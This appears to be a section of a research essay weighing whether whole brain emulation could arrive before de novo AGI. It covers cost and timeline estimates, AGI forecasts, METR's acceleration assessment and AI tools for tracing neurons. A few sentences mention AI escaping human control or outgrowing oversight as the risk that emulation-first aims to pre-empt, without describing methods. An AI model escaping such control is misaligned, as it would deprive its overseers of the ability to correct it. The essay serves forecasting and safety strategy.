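| *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, 2026 | Personal emulation | About $10 billion for equipment | Six months to over a year after AGI | AI does everything except the physical work |

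### A median of 2064

People sometimes credit the 2064 date to the roadmap that Sandberg and Bostrom published in 2008. It comes from the model Sandberg built six years later, which simulates 100,000 possible futures. In each one, emulation arrives when the last of three ingredients is ready:

T(emulation) = max[T(hardware), T(scanning), T(neuroscience)]

To find the hardware date, the model randomly samples how much biological detail an emulation needs, usually close to electrically detailed neurons. It then samples a computer budget between $1 million and $1 billion and calculates the year in which that budget buys enough computing. Serious scanning research starts at a random point in the 30 years after 2014 and typically takes about a decade. The neuroscience starts at the same time, but its duration varies much more, with a standard deviation of 30 years, because Sandberg had no comparable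 project to judge it by.

Of the successful runs, only 2.4% reach emulation before 2040, a quarter before 2053, half before 2064 and three-quarters before 2080. These figures leave out the 20% of runs in which computers never become good enough. If those count as failures, the year by which half of all runs succeed is closer to 2070.

Small changes to the inputs change the results a lot. With an older set of data on computing prices, the median is 2059 and the chance of emulation before 2040 rises to 10%, but 51% of runs never succeed. Hanson complained in *Computing cost floor soon* that Sandberg's curves bring the price of computing close to a permanent floor by about 2040. When Sandberg later tried curves with no floor, the median moved to 2115, because those curves follow the slow long-run trend in prices and miss the faster progress after 2000.

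Computing looks like less of an obstacle now than it did in 2014. Hardware arrived last in 56% of Sandberg's model runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. But a year of computing for one emulation now costs about $350 million on the middle estimate, which is within his range of budgets. If that estimate is right, the date depends mainly on scanning and neuroscience, and Sandberg describes the model's assumptions about those as his own guesses. He says readers should take its predictions "with a great deal of salt".

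In a 2013 paper, Eth, Foust and Whale considered the prospects for emulation over the next half-century, which ends around Sandberg's median date. Hanson has a longer horizon of up to a century. He is mainly interested in what happens once emulations are affordable, and in his talk at the 2023 workshop, summarized by Foresight Institute, he predicted that the transition to an economy run by emulations would take less than a decade. In 2024 he still expected emulations to arrive before other kinds of cheap AGI. That fits with his long horizon only because he also expects AGI to take a very long time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) instead reports central estimates for AGI in the 2030s, from prediction markets and models based on computing power.

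### The fast plans

Robert McIntyre of Nectome gave the earliest date. In his 2023 talk he proposed scanning the fine structure of a whole human brain, including every synapse, within a year and for less than $100 million. Experiments on simpler brains would come first. He wanted every stage of the software to be differentiable, so that errors in the final model could be used to adjust the earlier stages automatically, as in neural network training. He suggested modeling plasticity with transformers that can take in an unlimited amount of past activity.

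McIntyre's scan budget is hard to meet with microscopes. A hundred million dollars buys about 400 of them at $250,000 each, so each would have to scan 3,000 cubic millimeters of brain in the year. That is about 2,300 times the rate of LICONN, the expansion method demonstrated in 2025, on an ordinary microscope, and 40 times the rate it might reach with much faster optics. X-rays fit the budget better. Rao puts the cost of a custom X-ray beamline at $10–20 million, so the budget is defensible if Logan Collins is right that one beamline could scan the whole brain in a year.

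The date looks much worse. Five years from McIntyre's talk is May 2028, and by 2028 the main US program aims to have scanned a thirtieth of a mouse brain, which is about 1/72,000 the size of a human brain. Nobody has faithfully emulated even one of the simpler brains that were supposed to come first. At the 2024 workshop, Aurelia Song, speaking for Nectome, discussed training a video model on functional MRI scans and modeling the connections between neurons, and thought that combining these methods might work best. Rao's summary of the talk mentions no date or budget.

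Dalrymple's plan is slower and much more expensive, but he published the calculations behind it. He would cut up the brain, expand the pieces, label the receptor proteins at the synapses and image the pieces in parallel on light-sheet microscopes. He rejected ultrasound-powered sensors scattered through the brain ("neural dust") and electron microscopy, which shows a cell's membrane but not the proteins in it. To learn how structure produces activity, researchers would record activity in organoids (small clumps of brain tissue grown from human cells) and in living slices of human brain. They would then scan the same tissue and train AI to predict the recordings from the scans.

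Dalrymple calculated the number of microscopes in *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*. Expanding a 1,400-cubic-centimeter nervous system 11-fold in each direction gives about 1.9 cubic meters of gel. A light-sheet microscope covers about 10⁻¹⁴ cubic meters a second, and ten years is about 3 × 10⁸ seconds, so

1.9 ÷ (10⁻¹⁴ × 3 × 10⁸) ≈ 600,000 microscopes.

At $200,000 each, the 600,000 microscopes would cost $120 billion. With one per square meter, they would fill a building about the size of Tesla's factory in Nevada. Mass production would reduce the cost. If the price fell by a fifth with every doubling of output, the last microscope would cost 1.4% as much as the first. The dialogue puts the whole project at 15 years and about $500 billion.

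He also priced an X-ray version, assuming that research would make X-ray imaging ten times faster, reaching one cubic millimeter a minute. The expanded brain would then take about 3,000 beamline-years, so 300 beamlines at $10 million each could finish in ten years for $3 billion. X-rays can distinguish very few labels, so this version works only if researchers can infer a synapse's receptors from its size and the type of cell it belongs to. Testing that would still require the protein labels, on samples from every region of the brain.

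Some of Dalrymple's technical assumptions have held up. LICONN scans brain tissue about six times faster than he assumed for light-sheet microscopes. At that speed, a ten-year scan would need about 90,000 microscopes, which would cost $18 billion at his price. The cost would rise to about $70 billion if researchers had to image everything four times to capture 20 proteins. The SYNAPSE consortium has reached the X-ray speed he hoped for, but only on unexpanded tissue. If it achieved its next target and the method worked in gel, 25 beamlines could replace the 300.

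Labeling the proteins has always been the weak point of the plan. Dalrymple thought there was about a 70% chance that membrane proteins would be a serious obstacle, and about a 30% chance that glia would be. He focused on membranes because people react too quickly for chemicals to diffuse much farther than across a synapse. He argued that the rest of the processing must therefore be electrical and depend on proteins in the cell membrane.

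Readers of the dialogue objected that this covers only fast thought and leaves out the slower chemistry of learning. Dalrymple agreed that an upload made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. One commenter wondered whether a mathematics olympiad medalist uploaded just before the exam might still do well on it. Another replied that an upload of the physicist Edward Witten that could not build on new ideas would still know a lot of string theory but could not write groundbreaking papers about it.

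Dalrymple said he would spend a first billion dollars setting up several research organizations. Two would try different ways of labeling many proteins, and others would build a dedicated X-ray beamline, grow organoids, train the AI and design robotic assembly lines for microscopes. He would also finish the worm emulation. But he commented under the dialogue that he was "not in fact pursuing uploading these days", partly because he doubted it would save the world even if the uploads could learn. He had designed his talk around a ten-year AI timeline, which a 15-year project would miss by five years.

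The high-fidelity working group of 2024, which included Michael Andregg and Niccolò Zanichelli, was more optimistic about cost. Its members estimated $2–4 billion for a human connectome, a functional model and the means to run it efficiently. They allowed about ten years for research and about five to build the first emulation. Rao's summary gives the total as ten years, which suggests the two periods overlap. They also expected mouse data in two to five years, so as early as 2026, but nobody has a mouse connectome yet. Zanichelli's later report puts the cost of human emulation above $10 billion.

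The low-fidelity group wanted to avoid most of the scanning by fitting models to recordings and behavior. Its members estimated $20 million and four years for a mouse, $100 million and five to six years for a macaque, and $1–2 billion and seven years for a human. Elsewhere in the report, they allow 20 years for a comprehensive human model. Rao describes all these figures as ballpark estimates that participants did not fully agree on.

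### From a fly to a mouse to a human

Schons expects researchers to work up through larger and larger brains, and his dates depend on each stage succeeding. He thinks an accurate emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or a larval fish, could arrive between 2029 and 2034 and would cost about $100 million. The money would turn scattered laboratory work into a production line that records and scans the whole brains of many animals. With enough of these datasets, researchers could learn by experiment which kinds of data improve an emulation and how much of each a larger brain would need.

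If that works, Schons expects a first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human emulation by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic and says costs could easily be ten times higher. The mouse emulation could take ten years longer, and the human emulation 20 to 50 years longer, which would delay it to as late as the late 2090s.

Schons's central estimate of tens of billions of dollars for a complete emulation is less than the $100 billion that the same essay gives for a first human connectome alone. This is partly because he calculated the connectome at today's prices for microscopes and storage, while the emulation budget is for a project two decades away. But for the mouse, he expects the emulation to cost several times as much as the first map. If the same ratio held for humans, a $100 billion map would imply an emulation costing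 several hundred billion. His estimate therefore depends on scanning getting much cheaper.

Dividing his budgets by the number of neurons gives about $700 per neuron for a $100 million fly emulation, $14 for a $1 billion mouse and 35 cents for a $30 billion human. The budgets therefore assume that the cost per neuron will fall about 50-fold between fly and mouse and another 40-fold between mouse and human. The first drop should be easier than it sounds, because the fly budget pays for many animals and a lot of trial and error, but that reasoning doesn't apply to the second.

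Zanichelli and colleagues spread a similar program over a ladder of projects:

| Budget | Examples of what it would pay for |
|---|---|
| $100,000 | roadmaps, workshops, a catalog of existing public data |
| $1 million | missing electrical recordings from worms, flies and fish; labels for about 100 molecules |
| $10 million | a 10 mm³ map of mouse brain; recordings and scans of 5–20 insects; a complete worm project |
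| $100 million | an emulation of an insect; a first mouse connectome |
| $1 billion | an emulation of a mouse; partial human connectomes |
| Over $10 billion | a human emulation, in about a decade or more |

They compare the top step with the Human Genome Project and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The genome project took 13 years and cost about $3 billion. A $30 billion emulation would cost ten times as much, before inflation, or about 20 years of CERN's budget. Governments have paid for science on that scale before, though rarely for one result.

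The Human Genome Project is a good comparison for scanning but not for the rest of the work. When it began, biologists could already sequence DNA and knew what a finished genome would look like. Sandberg expected scanning to take about as long as the genome project, but he thought nobody could find the right comparison for turning scans into models until the work was well under way. Europe's Human Brain Project may be a closer parallel for the modeling. Foresight Institute describes it as a billion-dollar project that damaged the field's credibility.

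Zanichelli and colleagues built an online budget calculator that breaks down the costs for a chosen animal and imaging method. Its formulas and data are public, so anyone who disagrees with the published costs can change an assumption, such as the speed of a microscope, and see how the total changes. The calculator cannot determine what data an emulation needs.

Early tests of these schedules are the fish connectome that Schons expected in 2026 and the US mouse program's targets for 2028 and 2033. The most important date for Schons's path is 2034, the end of his range for a small-animal emulation. If researchers still cannot emulate a fly by then, his schedule for mice and humans will no longer have a basis.

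### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as success. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, expert dates are generally for simulating a brain for a few seconds, and so is Schons's. That may misread Schons, who lists plasticity among the requirements for any viable emulation, but he promises only a generic human brain. Dalrymple's plan would copy a particular person, though the copy would probably be unable to form new memories. Emulation-first needs emulations that can learn, and preferably copies of chosen people, but hardly any of the published dates before 2050 clearly cover both.

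Forecasters also differ over which technical improvements to count in advance. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, Dalrymple's figure for an X-ray scan was about 3,000 times as high as Collins's, although both started from the same basic method. Dalrymple wanted to expand the tissue 11-fold instead of 4-fold, which makes the volume about 20 times larger. He attributed the remaining factor of about 150 to Collins combining several improvements that nobody had yet achieved together. Collins replied that his newer estimates still gave a one-year scan with 11-fold expansion.

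Another disagreement is over how much researchers can skip. Schons plans to emulate small animals first because their behavior gives him something to check, though each stage takes years. For example, researchers who emulate a worm can check whether the emulation remembers where the worm learned to find food. Dalrymple hoped to do much of the testing on organoids, which are small enough to record completely. This could be much faster, but an organoid has no behavior to check, so researchers can only compare patterns of activity, and Sandberg worried that endlessly adjusting parameters could make the wrong model fit very well.

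Differences in funding explain less of the gap than one might expect. Dalrymple assumed unlimited funding and still estimated that the work would take 15 years. Schons's budget for human emulation is perhaps a tenth of Dalrymple's, and his date is about ten years later. A richer sponsor could buy more microscopes but would still have to wait for results from one animal before designing the scan of the next.

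The shortest schedule relies on AI instead. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* allows 3–12 months to work out how neurons change with experience, 2–4 months to test the method on mice and 2–4 months to scan a human. Those ranges add up to 7–20 months, although the memo gives a best case of about six. The schedule starts only once AI can do all of the analysis and design better than people, so the emulation would arrive after de novo AGI.

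## Why de novo AGI is expected to arrive first

Nearly everyone who compares brain emulation with de novo AGI expects AGI to come first, for four main reasons. Engineers can build a thinking machine without copying a brain, they can test software much faster than tissue, they can sell AI long before they finish it, and AI already seems close to general ability. The last reason matters most, because emulation might overcome the other three disadvantages given enough time.

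### Building a mind without copying one

AISafety.info uses the analogy of someone in 1900 guessing whether the first flying machine would copy a bird. Studying birds would have helped inventors mainly by teaching them the aerodynamics they needed to build a much simpler fixed-wing machine. An inventor with a mechanical bird that mostly worked could have adapted it into an airplane. By the same reasoning, partial knowledge of the brain should produce brain-like AI before it produces an emulation.

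Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AGI, titled one essay "Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain". He thinks much of the brain's size and complexity comes from things an AGI's source code would not need. An engineer can borrow a useful learning method from the brain and ignore the rest, but an emulation has to reproduce even parts whose purpose nobody knows.

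Eth similarly argued in 2017 that brain-like AI requires a better grasp of concepts, while emulation requires more knowledge of details and more computing to simulate them. He also thought emulation was unlikely without nanoscale probes that could study the inside of synapses in living brains on a large scale, and nobody has such probes yet.

A supporter of emulation-first could answer that researchers should copy the brain's details without learning how its algorithms work, so that nobody could turn those algorithms into AI. Byrnes agrees that this is the only way emulation could precede brain-inspired AGI, but *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (Byrnes, 2023) gives reasons to doubt that it would work. One is that when a model of a poorly understood circuit misbehaves, its builders cannot easily tell which of thousands of estimated values is wrong,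 or whether they left something out.

The best evidence against his pessimism is Philip Shiu's fly model, which produced realistic feeding activity from little more than a wiring diagram, though it covers only fast signaling in an insect.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* uses the argument about partial knowledge to object to the research itself. It argues that solving nearly all the problems of emulation would be very good, but solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of them would be bad, because AI developers would benefit first. A research program that makes progress is much more likely to end up in that range than to finish. In a reply, Byrnes mostly agreed but defended whole-brain connectomics, and said that certain connectomics projects were among the things he was most enthusiastic about.

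*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that an extra $100 million spent on emulation before AGI would bring AGI forward by about a day, which it considers a small danger. If so, emulation research is less harmful than its critics fear. But large language models were built without a map of the brain, which suggests that AI developers have already found a workable design that doesn't copy it.

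### Fast experiments and slow ones

AI researchers can often change a program, try it on a small model and see the result within hours. Emulation researchers have to wait for living cells to grow or for chemicals to soak through tissue. Even on the memo's optimistic assumption, each round of building, testing and improving a method for scanning mouse brains would take two months.

Suppose a problem takes 30 rounds of trial and error. Solving it takes five years if each round takes two months, and a month if each round takes a day.

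The contrast is less extreme in practice. AI researchers have to wait for scarce chips, and their largest training runs can take months. Laboratories can also run tissue experiments in parallel, testing a hundred stains instead of one in a two-month round. Parallel tests help less, though, when each result determines what to try next.

AI research also speeds itself up. Eth pointed out that better chips let researchers test more algorithms, while better algorithms help engineers design chips. By late 2026, AI models were also doing some of the research. An unfinished emulation does much less to speed up emulation research, although AI tools can help with parts of it.

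### Revenue and capital

People already pay for AI that falls well short of general ability, and the income helps fund the next model. A partly built brain emulation cannot do a share of a person's work, so its builders depend on grants and patient investors until it is nearly finished.

The memo puts funding for emulation in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, compared with hundreds of billions for AI. If emulation gets $30 million and AI gets $300 billion, AI gets $10,000 for every dollar emulation does. Some AI funding also helps emulation, since both need chips, but very little of it pays for microscopes or tissue.

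Emulation's funding disadvantage results from human choices, unlike the slowness of working with tissue. A government or a few very rich donors could multiply the field's budget at once. According to the memo, spending on the scale of AI research would "meaningfully shift timelines" but is unlikely before AGI. The memo also predicts that more money would have almost no useful effect if AGI is less than five years away, because such a small field would need years to hire and train people and build laboratories.

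Emulation might attract private investors if it produced something useful along the way. Schons hopes that accurate brain models will let scientists study the computational solutions that evolution found and use them elsewhere. Those solutions could be valuable, but one obvious use for them is in AI, so the most profitable by-product of emulation might help people build de novo AGI.

### How close AI is

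These arguments would leave room for emulation if AGI were a century away. Recent evidence suggests it is much closer.

The most important new evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks interviewing about 15 Anthropic employees and examining employee surveys, test results for released and unreleased models, and data on computing and staffing. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. It found no obvious bottleneck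 that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling means more than it may seem to. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. AI improves through more training compute and through better algorithms, which get more out of the same compute. Let c be the growth rate from added compute and a the growth rate from algorithms, so that overall progress is c + a. If overall progress doubles while c stays the same, the algorithms must improve at a rate of

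2(c + a) − c = c + 2a,

which is 2 + c/a times the old rate. Cotra thinks this works out to roughly 2.5 to 3 times, and uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If compute for experiments and researchers' labor matter equally, progress on algorithms grows with the square root of labor, so making it 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times as much labor. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that it now takes about 10 times as much. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12. If the acceleration keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

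The measurement is uncertain. According to Lorica, the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore cannot check the main reasons for the conclusion. Still, Anthropic said in a filing with US financial regulators that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress.

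Even if METR's figures are right, progress on well-defined tasks may not carry over to other work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They have begun testing whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, and in their first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected the leading agents' papers. GPT-6 Astra similarly scores much higher in mathematics than in office work.

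This is the best reason to doubt that AGI is imminent, but it is a weaker reason to expect decades of delay, because a gap between two kinds of task can grow while AI improves at both. Kapoor and colleagues themselves expect capabilities to keep improving quickly.

### What current forecasts predict

Forecasters' dates for AGI range from 2027 to the next century, partly because the forecasts are for different events. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on whether such predictions can be scored, compares several of them. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining the term. The report judged two of the ten predictions in the previous year's edition correct, five partly correct and three wrong.

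The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines its milestones more carefully. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human team without AI. A later milestone is AI that can automate all white-collar work.

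The longest of the recent forecasts comes from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the panel's latest predictions. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

| Forecast | When made | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| *State of AI Report*, as described by Lee | October 2026 | AGI, not defined | 2027 |
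| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* | 2026 | AGI | Probably within 5–10 years |
| Prediction markets and models based on computing power, as reviewed by Sarma and colleagues | Early 2026 | AGI, under varying definitions | Central estimates in the 2030s |
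| Survey of AI researchers, as reported by Sarma and colleagues | 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | Median 2047 |
| The same survey | 2023 | Full automation of labor | Median 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, as reported by Lee | April–May 2026 | AI beats top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the human cost | Median 2050 |

The 2027 forecasts are recent. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened only slightly. Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029 at 50%. Three months later, the whole group expected one in 2027, mainly because of METR's assessment.

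This change deserves some caution. The group estimates that AI has already progressed 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. In August, even its most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of so large a speedup by November, so the model's later forecasts may also be wrong. The group also rushed out its update because it thought the matter urgent. However, the several simpler methods it tried gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Even the earliest published date for a human emulation, Robert McIntyre's 2028, would be too late under most of these methods.

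The panel's median of 2050 is the most favorable to emulation arriving first among the 2026 forecasts, and it is close to Schons's optimistic date for a generic emulation. But the panelists made their predictions before METR's assessment. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

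Todd's comparison is a reason to give less weight to the panel's long timelines, but it is not decisive, because a good record over 18 months does not guarantee a good forecast for 2050.

The cost condition also makes the panel's date less useful for judging whether brain emulation could arrive first. AI could escape human control while it still cost more than five times as much as a human expert, and emulations would be far too expensive to meet the condition.

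Sarma and colleagues find that researchers' answers can shift by 10 to 15 years when a survey describes the same event differently. The 2047 median was 13 years earlier than the previous year's survey median. Estimates on the forecasting platform Metaculus for two versions of AGI fell from about 50 years away to about five. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters and finds that all have shortened their estimates but none seems especially reliable. It places AGI before 2030 within the range of expert opinion.

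Planners of an emulation program therefore cannot rely on any particular AGI date. But the program would take at least two decades even on Schons's optimistic schedule, and most of the current forecasts in the table put AGI much sooner than that.

### Unlikely by default, or impossible to arrange

AISafety.info reports that researchers tend to believe emulation will not arrive first by default. Several strategists go further and believe that nobody could make it arrive first.

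In an online discussion, Byrnes judged it very unlikely that emulation would arrive before AGI, even with advocacy and targeted funding. For that reason, he has not thought hard about whether it would be good for emulation to come first. He guessed that emulation was something like 100 years away, though he said nobody really knows. He would not rule out AGI based on the brain's algorithms within 20 or 30 years.

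His reason would apply even to a very well-funded program. Research aimed at understanding the brain would help developers of brain-inspired AGI before an emulation was finished, and a program that tried to copy the brain without understanding it might never produce a working copy.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo by the LessWrong user djbinder, also argues that investment before AGI is unlikely to change the order. It finds "essentially no overlap" between the dates for emulation and those for AGI, and says this seems to be the view of everyone who has thought about it, though Hanson is a clear exception. The memo argues against funding on practical grounds: the field is too small to absorb money quickly, the work on learning rules may need near-AGI tools, and nobody is likely to spend as much as AI companies do. One commenter agreed that emulation was "a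 bad investment of time or money".

These people claim that human emulation cannot arrive before de novo AGI while AI keeps advancing. None of them claims that emulation is physically impossible, and according to the memo, it could follow AGI by a year or so. Byrnes's argument depends on how brains work and how hard they are to copy. The memo's argument depends more on what governments and investors choose to do, and it makes an exception for a global moratorium on AI development.

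The evidence for the weaker claim is therefore very strong, since AI leads in funding, speed of experiments and results. The stronger claim is convincing for the next five or ten years, because no plausible budget would be enough to complete the remaining steps toward emulation in that time. It is less certain after that, because AI progress and emulation are both hard to predict over several decades.

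### If AGI takes longer than expected

According to AISafety.info, Hanson thinks AGI might take more than a century. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, and some of the researchers in expert surveys also expect long timelines. If they are right, emulation has a good chance of arriving first. Even a human emulation in the late 2090s, the slow end of Schons's range, could still come before AGI.

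Hanson's forecast for AI is the weak point, because a supporter who adopts it has to explain why systems that already speed up AI research would need another century to reach general ability.

Another possibility is that machine learning stalls. Today's methods might keep making models better at mathematics and programming, where training can reward correct answers, but never make them reliable at open-ended work. There is little sign of a general slowdown yet. Todd lists four sources of progress: training on more data, reinforcement learning, letting models think for longer, and software that lets models act as agents. He predicted in 2025 that all four would keep working through 2028, and says they have so far.

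On Schons's optimistic schedule, a stall would have to last more than 20 years for even a generic emulation to arrive first. Other kinds of AI might also keep advancing during a pause in progress on large language models. If Byrnes is right that brain-inspired AGI could arrive within a few decades, it might come before emulation, and neuroscience funded for emulation might help researchers build it.

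A stall in AI progress would help emulation most if it left AI able to trace neurons and fit models but not to replace researchers. Emulation projects would then have excellent tools and no immediate competitor.

Kapoor and colleagues give a different reason to expect more time. They argue that AI will transform society, but at a pace that depends more on human and organizational change than on AI's capabilities. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. If the same holds across the economy, transformative AI could arrive well after AGI.

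Slow adoption of AI would help emulation-first only to a limited extent. The strategy requires emulations to be at work before AI outgrows human oversight, and AI could do that inside a few companies while most hospitals and offices were still adapting. Slow adoption might also delay the danger, since AI may need access to factories, laboratories and institutions before it can do much harm, but nothing suggests a delay of several decades. Emulation faces similar obstacles because its researchers need laboratories, trained staff, human brain tissue and legal permission to scan someone who will not survive the process.

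### What ten years would be worth

A simple calculation shows how the dates interact. Divide the possible dates for AGI into three periods. For each, multiply the probability that AGI arrives then by the chance that emulation is ready before it, and add up the results:

P(emulation first) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃

The weights w below are illustrative, with most of the probability on AGI before 2035, as someone who took the shorter forecasts seriously might choose. The default chances p roughly follow Sandberg's 2014 model, assuming AGI arrives around 2042 in the middle period and around 2065 in the last. They include his 20% chance that emulation never succeeds.

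The faster case assumes emulation arrives ten years earlier. The chance for the first period stays at about zero, because a program starting now could hardly bring emulation forward by ten years before 2035.

| AGI arrives | Illustrative weight | Chance emulation is ready, default | Contribution | Chance if ten years sooner | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2035 | 75% | about 0% | 0% | about 0% | 0% |
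| 2035–2050 | 15% | 4% | 0.6% | 20% | 3.0% |
| After 2050 | 10% | 40% | 4.0% | 55% | 5.5% |
| Total | 100% | | 4.6% | | 8.5% |

Bringing emulation forward by a decade adds about four percentage points to the chance that it arrives first. That nearly doubles the chance but still leaves it below 10%. The acceleration makes the biggest difference in the middle period, where the chance rises fivefold, but that period has only 15% of the weight.

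Even these totals are generous, because Sandberg's model dates only the first emulation of one brain, and a single emulation would not be enough.

The result depends heavily on the AGI forecast. Someone who accepted the Forecasting Research Institute panel's median might weight the three periods at 20%, 30% and 50%. The default total would then be about 21%, and a ten-year acceleration would raise it to about 34%. The same program is worth about three times as much to this person as to someone using the table's weights.

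Delaying AI can also raise the chance that emulation arrives first by as much as speeding up emulation does. If ten percentage points of probability in the table move from "before 2035" to "after 2050", and emulation stays on its default schedule, the total rises from 4.6% to 8.6%. Bringing emulation forward by ten years produces about the same gain.

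## Using AI tools to speed up emulation

Bringing emulation forward by ten years would require neuroscience to move much faster, and AI is the most obvious way to speed it up. AI too weak to transform the world might still do enough of the research for people to finish an emulation before stronger AI arrives. In Salamon's bolder version, a partly controlled AGI produces the emulations, so people would also have to keep control of that AGI until the work is done.

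### Tracing neurons

AI has helped most with proofreading. Google's tracing system, PATHFINDER, divides brain images into fragments of neurons and finds possible ways to join them. A neural network then scores how closely each combined shape resembles a real neuron. Schons explains that the network learned how real neurons branch and curve by training on thousands of human-verified reconstructions. PATHFINDER rejects the implausible joins, which a person would otherwise have to find and undo.

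The developers of PATHFINDER, an AI tool for reconstructing neurons, tested it on all the axons in a sample of mouse cortex. *Accelerating Neuron Reconstruction with PATHFINDER* reports about a tenth as many errors as with the best earlier method. It puts proofreading throughput for a whole mouse brain at up to 84 times the rate assumed in earlier estimates, which Schons describes as an 80-fold saving in human work.

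Schons gives PATHFINDER's speed as about 67,200 cubic micrometers of tissue per hour. If this means an hour of a proofreader's time, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimeters would still take 7.4 million hours, or about 3,600 person-years. A later Google result supports this reading. Januszewski and Rieger (2026), in *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*, calculate that 4.4% fewer errors would save 157 person-years on a mouse brain, which also implies a total of about 3,600. Wellcome's estimate of 100,000 person-years is only about 28 times that total, so the 84-fold figure must be based on a higher starting point.

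A few hundred proofreaders could finish a mouse brain in a decade at that speed. A human brain would take about 8.6 million person-years.

Recent improvements have been smaller. Januszewski and Rieger got their 4.4% by training PATHFINDER partly on artificial neurons. They generated these with a model that learned from 1,795 verified mouse axons to turn a random cloud of points into a neuron-like shape, and experts could not tell its shapes from real ones. *Probe-EM* (2026) describes a tracing method that needs no training and cuts manual proofreading time by 33.4%. If each new method removed a third of the remaining work, it would take about 19 of them to bring a human brain down to 4,000 person-years, while two more 80-fold gains would bring it below that.

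No finished connectome has yet shown these savings. *ConnectomeBench* (Brown, Kirjner and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 33 person-years for proofreading the first complete map of a fly's brain. The larger male fly map of 2026 took 44 person-years, or about the same amount of work per neuron, even though the team used PATHFINDER. The team had worked on the map for a decade, so they probably did much of the proofreading before the tool was ready.

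General-purpose AI models can also do some proofreading. Brown and colleagues showed pictures of traced neurons, taken from three angles, to several models from early 2025. When the models had to choose which of two fragments, if either, belonged to a neuron, the best got about 80% right. They mostly struggled to notice when software had merged two neurons into one, and they did worse than human experts overall. Those models are now well out of date, and none had special training in connectomics, so the scores are weak evidence of what a current model could do.

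The remaining errors could matter a great deal to an emulation. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) finds that two reconstructions of the fly's compass circuit can differ about as much as two flies do, and that these differences break trained models of the circuit. So in an emulation of a particular person, tracing errors could obscure what makes that person's brain different from another's.

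### Predicting activity from structure

Nobody expects to record every neuron in a mammal's brain soon, so an AI that could predict neural activity from a scan would help emulation more than faster tracing would. Schons calls this approach "speculative" but "surprisingly underexplored". He thinks a series of increasingly large studies, probably costing tens of millions of dollars, could establish what data emulating a mammal's brain would require.

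The obstacle is a shortage of training examples. PATHFINDER had thousands of verified neurons to learn from, but a program that predicts neural activity needs wiring data and activity recordings from the same animal. Zanichelli and colleagues describe such datasets as exceptionally rare. The few that exist often lack the molecular labels that would help explain why two similar-looking neurons behave differently.

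Newer simulation software lets modelers adjust huge numbers of parameters at once to fit a recording, but many different settings can fit the same recording. Researchers still have to stimulate the neurons to find out which is right.

Recording depends mostly on sensors, probes and optics. AI might help engineers design better ones, but it cannot recover signals that no instrument picked up. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the amount of data researchers can record from a brain has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. At that pace, closing the 700-fold gap for a whole mouse brain would take about 24 years, and the 860,000-fold gap for a human brain about 50 years.

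### Writing simulations and choosing experiments

AI has made simulations much easier to build. When the male fly connectome came out in September 2026, Evan Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, used GPT-6 Astra to connect it to the game Minecraft within two days. The simulated activity of about 166,700 neurons steers a fly around a glass room, according to 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！* ("The Fruit-Fly *Matrix* Is Here!", 2026). Such work would previously have taken a team of engineers months.

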